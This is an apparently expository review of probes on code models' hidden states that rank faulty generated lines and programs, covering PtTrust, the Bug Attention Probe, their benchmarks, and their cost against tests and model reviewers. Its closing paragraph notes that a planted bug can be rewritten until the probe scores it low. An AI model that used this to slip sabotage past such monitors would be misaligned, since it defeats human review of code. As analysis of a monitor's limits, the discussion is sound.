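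A probe that responds to task difficulty may still help decide which changes to review first, since difficult changes deserve more attention even if the probe has detected nothing in the code itself. But a reviewer can also judge difficulty from the request or the size of the change, and simple word counts predicted success on LiveCodeBench nearly as well as hidden states did. A probe would be worth adding only if it ordered changes better than such visible information does.

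A score could also decide which changes go through slow or expensive tests. If a test run costs c, a missed fault costs L and the tests catch every fault, testing a change is worthwhile when its probability p of being faulty satisfies

p > c / L

Suppose a run costs $2 and a missed fault costs $50, so the threshold is 4%. Skipping the tests for the 740 unflagged changes saves $1,480 and lets through 20 faults that cost $1,000 in total, for a net saving of $480. If a missed fault costs $100 instead, the same policy loses $520. A team would need to know the fault rate among unflagged changes quite accurately, and Klassert's skill scores on BigCodeBench suggest that current probes can't provide it for that kind of code.

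Running the tests for suspicious changes first is safer than skipping any tests. Every test still runs, so a wrong score only delays finding a fault.

### PtTrust and the search for faulty lines

After a program fails, a probe can rank its lines against one another. The lines share a task, an author and a model, so differences between programs don't affect the ranking. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang and Nishikino, 2025) describes PtTrust, a system that ranks lines this way in two stages.

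In the first stage, a language model reads a large collection of programs, and the researchers record the hidden state at the end of each line in one of its early layers. Using only line endings reduced the data from about 9.9 million tokens to 280,000. A sparse autoencoder then compresses each hidden state s into a short list z, in which only the k largest values remain:

z = TopK(W(s − b₁) + b₂)

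W, b₁ and b₂ are adjusted in training, which has two aims. The autoencoder should be able to rebuild the hidden state from z, and the lists for a correct line and an incorrect one should lie at least a distance ε apart:

loss = |s − ŝ|² + max(0, ε − |z₁ − z₂|)²

Here ŝ is the rebuilt hidden state, z₁ belongs to a correct line, and z₂ belongs to an incorrect line. Huang and Nishikino call this stage unsupervised, although the second term requires knowing which line of a pair is wrong.

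Some of these pairs came from programs with annotated bugs and from HumanEval solutions to which people had added bugs. The researchers made others by corrupting solutions to 2,358 LeetCode problems, either swapping two lines, exchanging lines between programs, or deleting a line. Finer edits brought no significant improvement in preliminary experiments, and the researchers suspect that such edits change the hidden states too little. This is another reason to doubt that programs with small mutations are good training data for judging real mistakes.

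The second stage connects the compressed states to the model's own mistakes. The model answers 368 Python code generation and repair tasks. A small neural network then learns from the labelled answers to rank incorrect lines above correct ones, and longer incorrect lines above shorter ones.

PtTrust was tested on Code Llama 34B, StarCoder2 15B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The test tasks were editing code, translating programs between Python and Java, and repairing real Java bugs from Defects4J. Of these tasks, only repair appeared in the second stage's training data, and only in Python.

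Labels for the repair task came from comparing each answer with the known fix. For editing and translation, GPT-4o marked the faulty lines. To check its labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o to repair the same programs, and it failed on 185 of the 373 faulty translations. They inspected 42 of those failures by hand and found wrong labels in 10. The researchers consider the labels reliable overall, but with this much error, small differences between methods on translation are hard to trust.

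PtTrust had three kinds of competitor:

- Token uncertainty averages one minus the model's confidence in each token over the line.
- Lookback Lens measures how much the model attends to the prompt compared with the text it has just written.
- The plain probe uses the same small network as PtTrust but reads the original hidden states, without the first stage.

Each score below is the share of all faulty tokens that lie in the top-ranked line, using the better of two versions of Lookback Lens.

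| Faulty tokens in the top-ranked line (%) | Lookback Lens | Plain probe | Token uncertainty | PtTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama: editing | 10.0 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 34.9 |
| Code Llama: translation | 5.1 | 14.2 | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| Code Llama: repair | 11.0 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| StarCoder2: editing | 18.9 | 20.2 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| StarCoder2: translation | 11.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 21.6 |
| StarCoder2: repair | 14.9 | 10.3 | 19.2 | 20.7 |
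| Qwen: editing | 12.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen: translation | 1.9 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 17.7 |
| Qwen: repair | 13.1 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 19.3 |

PtTrust came first in eight of the nine comparisons. Its lead was largest on translation, where it found about six times as many faulty tokens as uncertainty did. Uncertainty, which needed no training, was a strong competitor on repair. With five lines instead of one, uncertainty overtook PtTrust for Code Llama (60.3% against 59.5%) and widened its lead for Qwen (58.8% against 42.9%).

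The comparison doesn't include choosing lines at random, but Lookback Lens's results give a rough estimate of how that would score. On Qwen's editing answers, Lookback Lens found 12% of the faulty tokens when it chose one line, 35% with three and 59% with five. Random choice would also find faulty tokens in proportion to the number of lines, so PtTrust's 29% with one line is probably a little more than twice the chance level.

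Line length may account for part of that advantage. A long faulty line contains more faulty tokens, so it counts for more in the score. PtTrust's training also explicitly favours long lines among the faulty ones. Ranking lines by length alone would show how much length contributes.

Huang and Nishikino also used PtTrust to judge whole programs, with a threshold set on the training tasks. Its accuracy on editing and translation was between 0.51 and 0.63. Always giving the more common answer would have scored between 0.52 and 0.69, based on the published failure counts. PtTrust beat this constant answer in three of the six cases, by at most 7.5 percentage points, and did worse in the other three. A developer could use it to help find the fault in a program that had already failed, but not to tell reliably which programs had failed.

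### Finding lines without line labels

Labels for individual lines are expensive, whereas a failed test or a later fix is enough to label a whole function as faulty. Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the Bug?*, trained their Bug Attention Probe with only these function-level labels. The probe receives the hidden states of all the tokens and learns how much weight to give each one when deciding whether the function is faulty. The score of a line is the sum of the weights of its tokens:

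score(line) = Σ a(token), over the tokens in the line

If the probe has learned to classify code based on the fault, the faulty line should score highest. Summing tends to give longer lines higher scores, so length may be a confounder here too.

The study compared the probe with language models on eight collections of faulty functions in Python, Java and C. The language models read each function and named the faulty line. On average, the probe ranked a faulty line first 35.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for GPT-4o. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a probe and model reviewers on the same bugs.

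However, three of the eight collections consist wholly or largely of syntax errors, which a compiler already reports. The table separates these from the other five, using averages calculated from the published scores.

| Faulty line ranked first (%) | All eight collections | Three with syntax errors | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random line | 8.7 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 27.9 | 12.3 |
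| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.2 | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.2 11B | 20.2 | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| Bug Attention Probe on Llama 3.2 11B | 35.0 | 54.1 | 23.5 |

The probe still did best on the other five collections, but it found the faulty line less than a quarter of the time. This is respectable for an 11-billion-parameter model compared with a 70-billion-parameter one, but not accurate enough for a reviewer who wants to read only one line. The prompted models are also old now, so the comparison doesn't show that the probe would beat a current model.

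On 437 bugs from a newer version of Defects4J, the Bug Attention Probe's score fell from 33.4% to 24.6%, and the linear probe's fell from 27.9% to 15.6%, slightly below the 16.6% for a random line. The prompted Llama model also did worse, falling from 26.9% to 21.5%, so the new bugs may be harder. The Bug Attention Probe clearly beat random choice, but its three-point lead over Llama could be luck with only 437 bugs. A simple probe may therefore lose its whole advantage over random choice on new bugs of the same general kind, even in the same programming language.

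Length was another limit. Stein and colleagues compared methods by function length, and all of them did little better than chance on functions of 60 lines or more. After the mandate at the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines. Those lines may be spread across several short functions, but the reviewer still has to judge how the functions work together.

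Klassert obtained line labels by having a model repair each faulty LiveCodeBench program and comparing the two versions. When the program was already known to be wrong, the best probe placed at least one faulty line among its top three in 81% of cases. This measure is more lenient than PtTrust's because finding one of several faulty lines is enough. How good 81% is also depends on how many lines are faulty. In a 20-line program, three lines chosen at random would include a faulty one 15% of the time if one line is faulty and 51% of the time if four are.

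Finding faulty lines was much harder when correct programs were mixed in. Klassert therefore proposes screening whole programs first, then ranking the lines in those that look risky. If the two steps made independent errors, combining the probe from the earlier example with this ranking would lead reviewers to a faulty line in about 65 of the 100 faulty changes. Reviewers would also read three lines in each of the 180 correct changes that the probe had flagged.

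*CoHalLo* (2025) uses code structure instead. It fine-tunes a separate model to detect faulty generated code, then uses a probe on that model's hidden states to try to rebuild the program's syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the program fit together. The method flags lines for inspection where the rebuilt tree differs from the real one. Because the hidden states come from the detector, the method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the code.

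### Tests, static analysis and model reviewers

Good tests are hard to replace with probes. Nearly all the experiments described so far use tests to define correctness, so a probe can at best predict the test results. Probes would be most useful when tests are slow or missing. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the model that wrote the code may also write its tests, and one misunderstanding can then affect both.

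Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it. It can report an undefined variable or an incompatible type, along with the line and the rule, but most such tools have no access to the user's request. If a model's hidden states mainly reflect whether code is broken, a probe trained on them would largely duplicate static analysis, with less useful explanations. To add something, the probe has to detect programs that run properly but solve the wrong problem.

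The most direct alternative to these signals is a language model that reviews code in words. It can compare a change with what was requested, explain faults and suggest repairs. On HumanEval programs, o4-mini's verdicts were much more accurate than AutoProbe's, but on longer project code neither did much better than always predicting that the code would fail.

The measured performance of model reviewers depends heavily on the setting. They caught nearly all the real bugs in Mahmud's single circuit modules but scored very poorly on the real software changes in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. Detection rates also don't account for false alarms. At their company, He and colleagues attributed about half of all comment events to review bots, and they note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

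Ribeiro and Devanbu found that a small model's hidden states can be more useful than its stated confidence, but a team that wants a review can ask a larger model instead. Stein and colleagues found that their probe's advantage over the model it was reading shrank as that model grew. Probes may be most promising for deciding which changes go to an expensive reviewer, since they would only need to be cheap to run and better than random selection.

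### Access and cost

Reading a model's hidden states requires access to the model itself. Companies that provide closed models usually return text, and sometimes token probabilities, so only they can probe the model that wrote the code. The developers in He and colleagues' study used Cursor and Claude Code, two commercial tools which would have this problem.

An outside team could have an open model read the finished code instead. Ribeiro and Devanbu stress that one model and its direction can score programs from any source, although their best results on other authors' programs may partly reflect differences in authorship. The open model also does not have access to what the original model computed while writing the code.

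Each reading model needs its own direction, and updating the model may require a new one. Three new frontier models reached the company's tools between September 2025 and February 2026. Defenders of the method can reply that refitting a direction takes only a few seconds and few labelled programs. A classifier trained on a model's own failures requires more work, because someone has to generate thousands of new programs and test them.

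Scoring is also quick. Scoring with the direction took 0.399 seconds per task, about twice as long as the 0.202 seconds for the trained ranker RankEF. But RankEF took so long to train that Ribeiro and Devanbu estimate it would have to rank roughly 3 million tasks before its faster scoring made up for the training time. If the provider probes the model while it writes code, the hidden states already exist, so scoring adds almost no computation.

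Stein and colleagues report a much larger saving over prompted models. Their probe needed 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 132 to 170 gigabytes for the prompted open models. They report that it used 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per bug, against 3.4 × 10¹³ for the best prompted model, a factor of about 1,500. But a model with 11 billion parameters performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations for a single token, so the figure seems to omit most of the computation needed to read the function. If that computation is counted for both models, the probe's advantage over a 70-billion-parameter model falls to a factor of about ten for a 400-token function.

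A saving of this size is still useful, but computation may be a small part of the cost of review. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each false alarm, the 180 false alarms in the earlier example take 30 hours. A slower method that produced half as many false alarms would save 15 hours of reviewing time for every 1,000 changes.

A further obstacle is that a change can be correct in its own file and still break an assumption made in another file in the repository. AutoProbe's tests on project code and the probes on coding agents are early steps toward covering whole repositories, but neither shows that a probe can find such a fault in a proposed change.

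These results all concern accidental bugs. Someone who plants a bug can make it look ordinary and, with access to the same open model and probe, keep rewriting it until the risk score is low. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a change from an untrusted author is safe.
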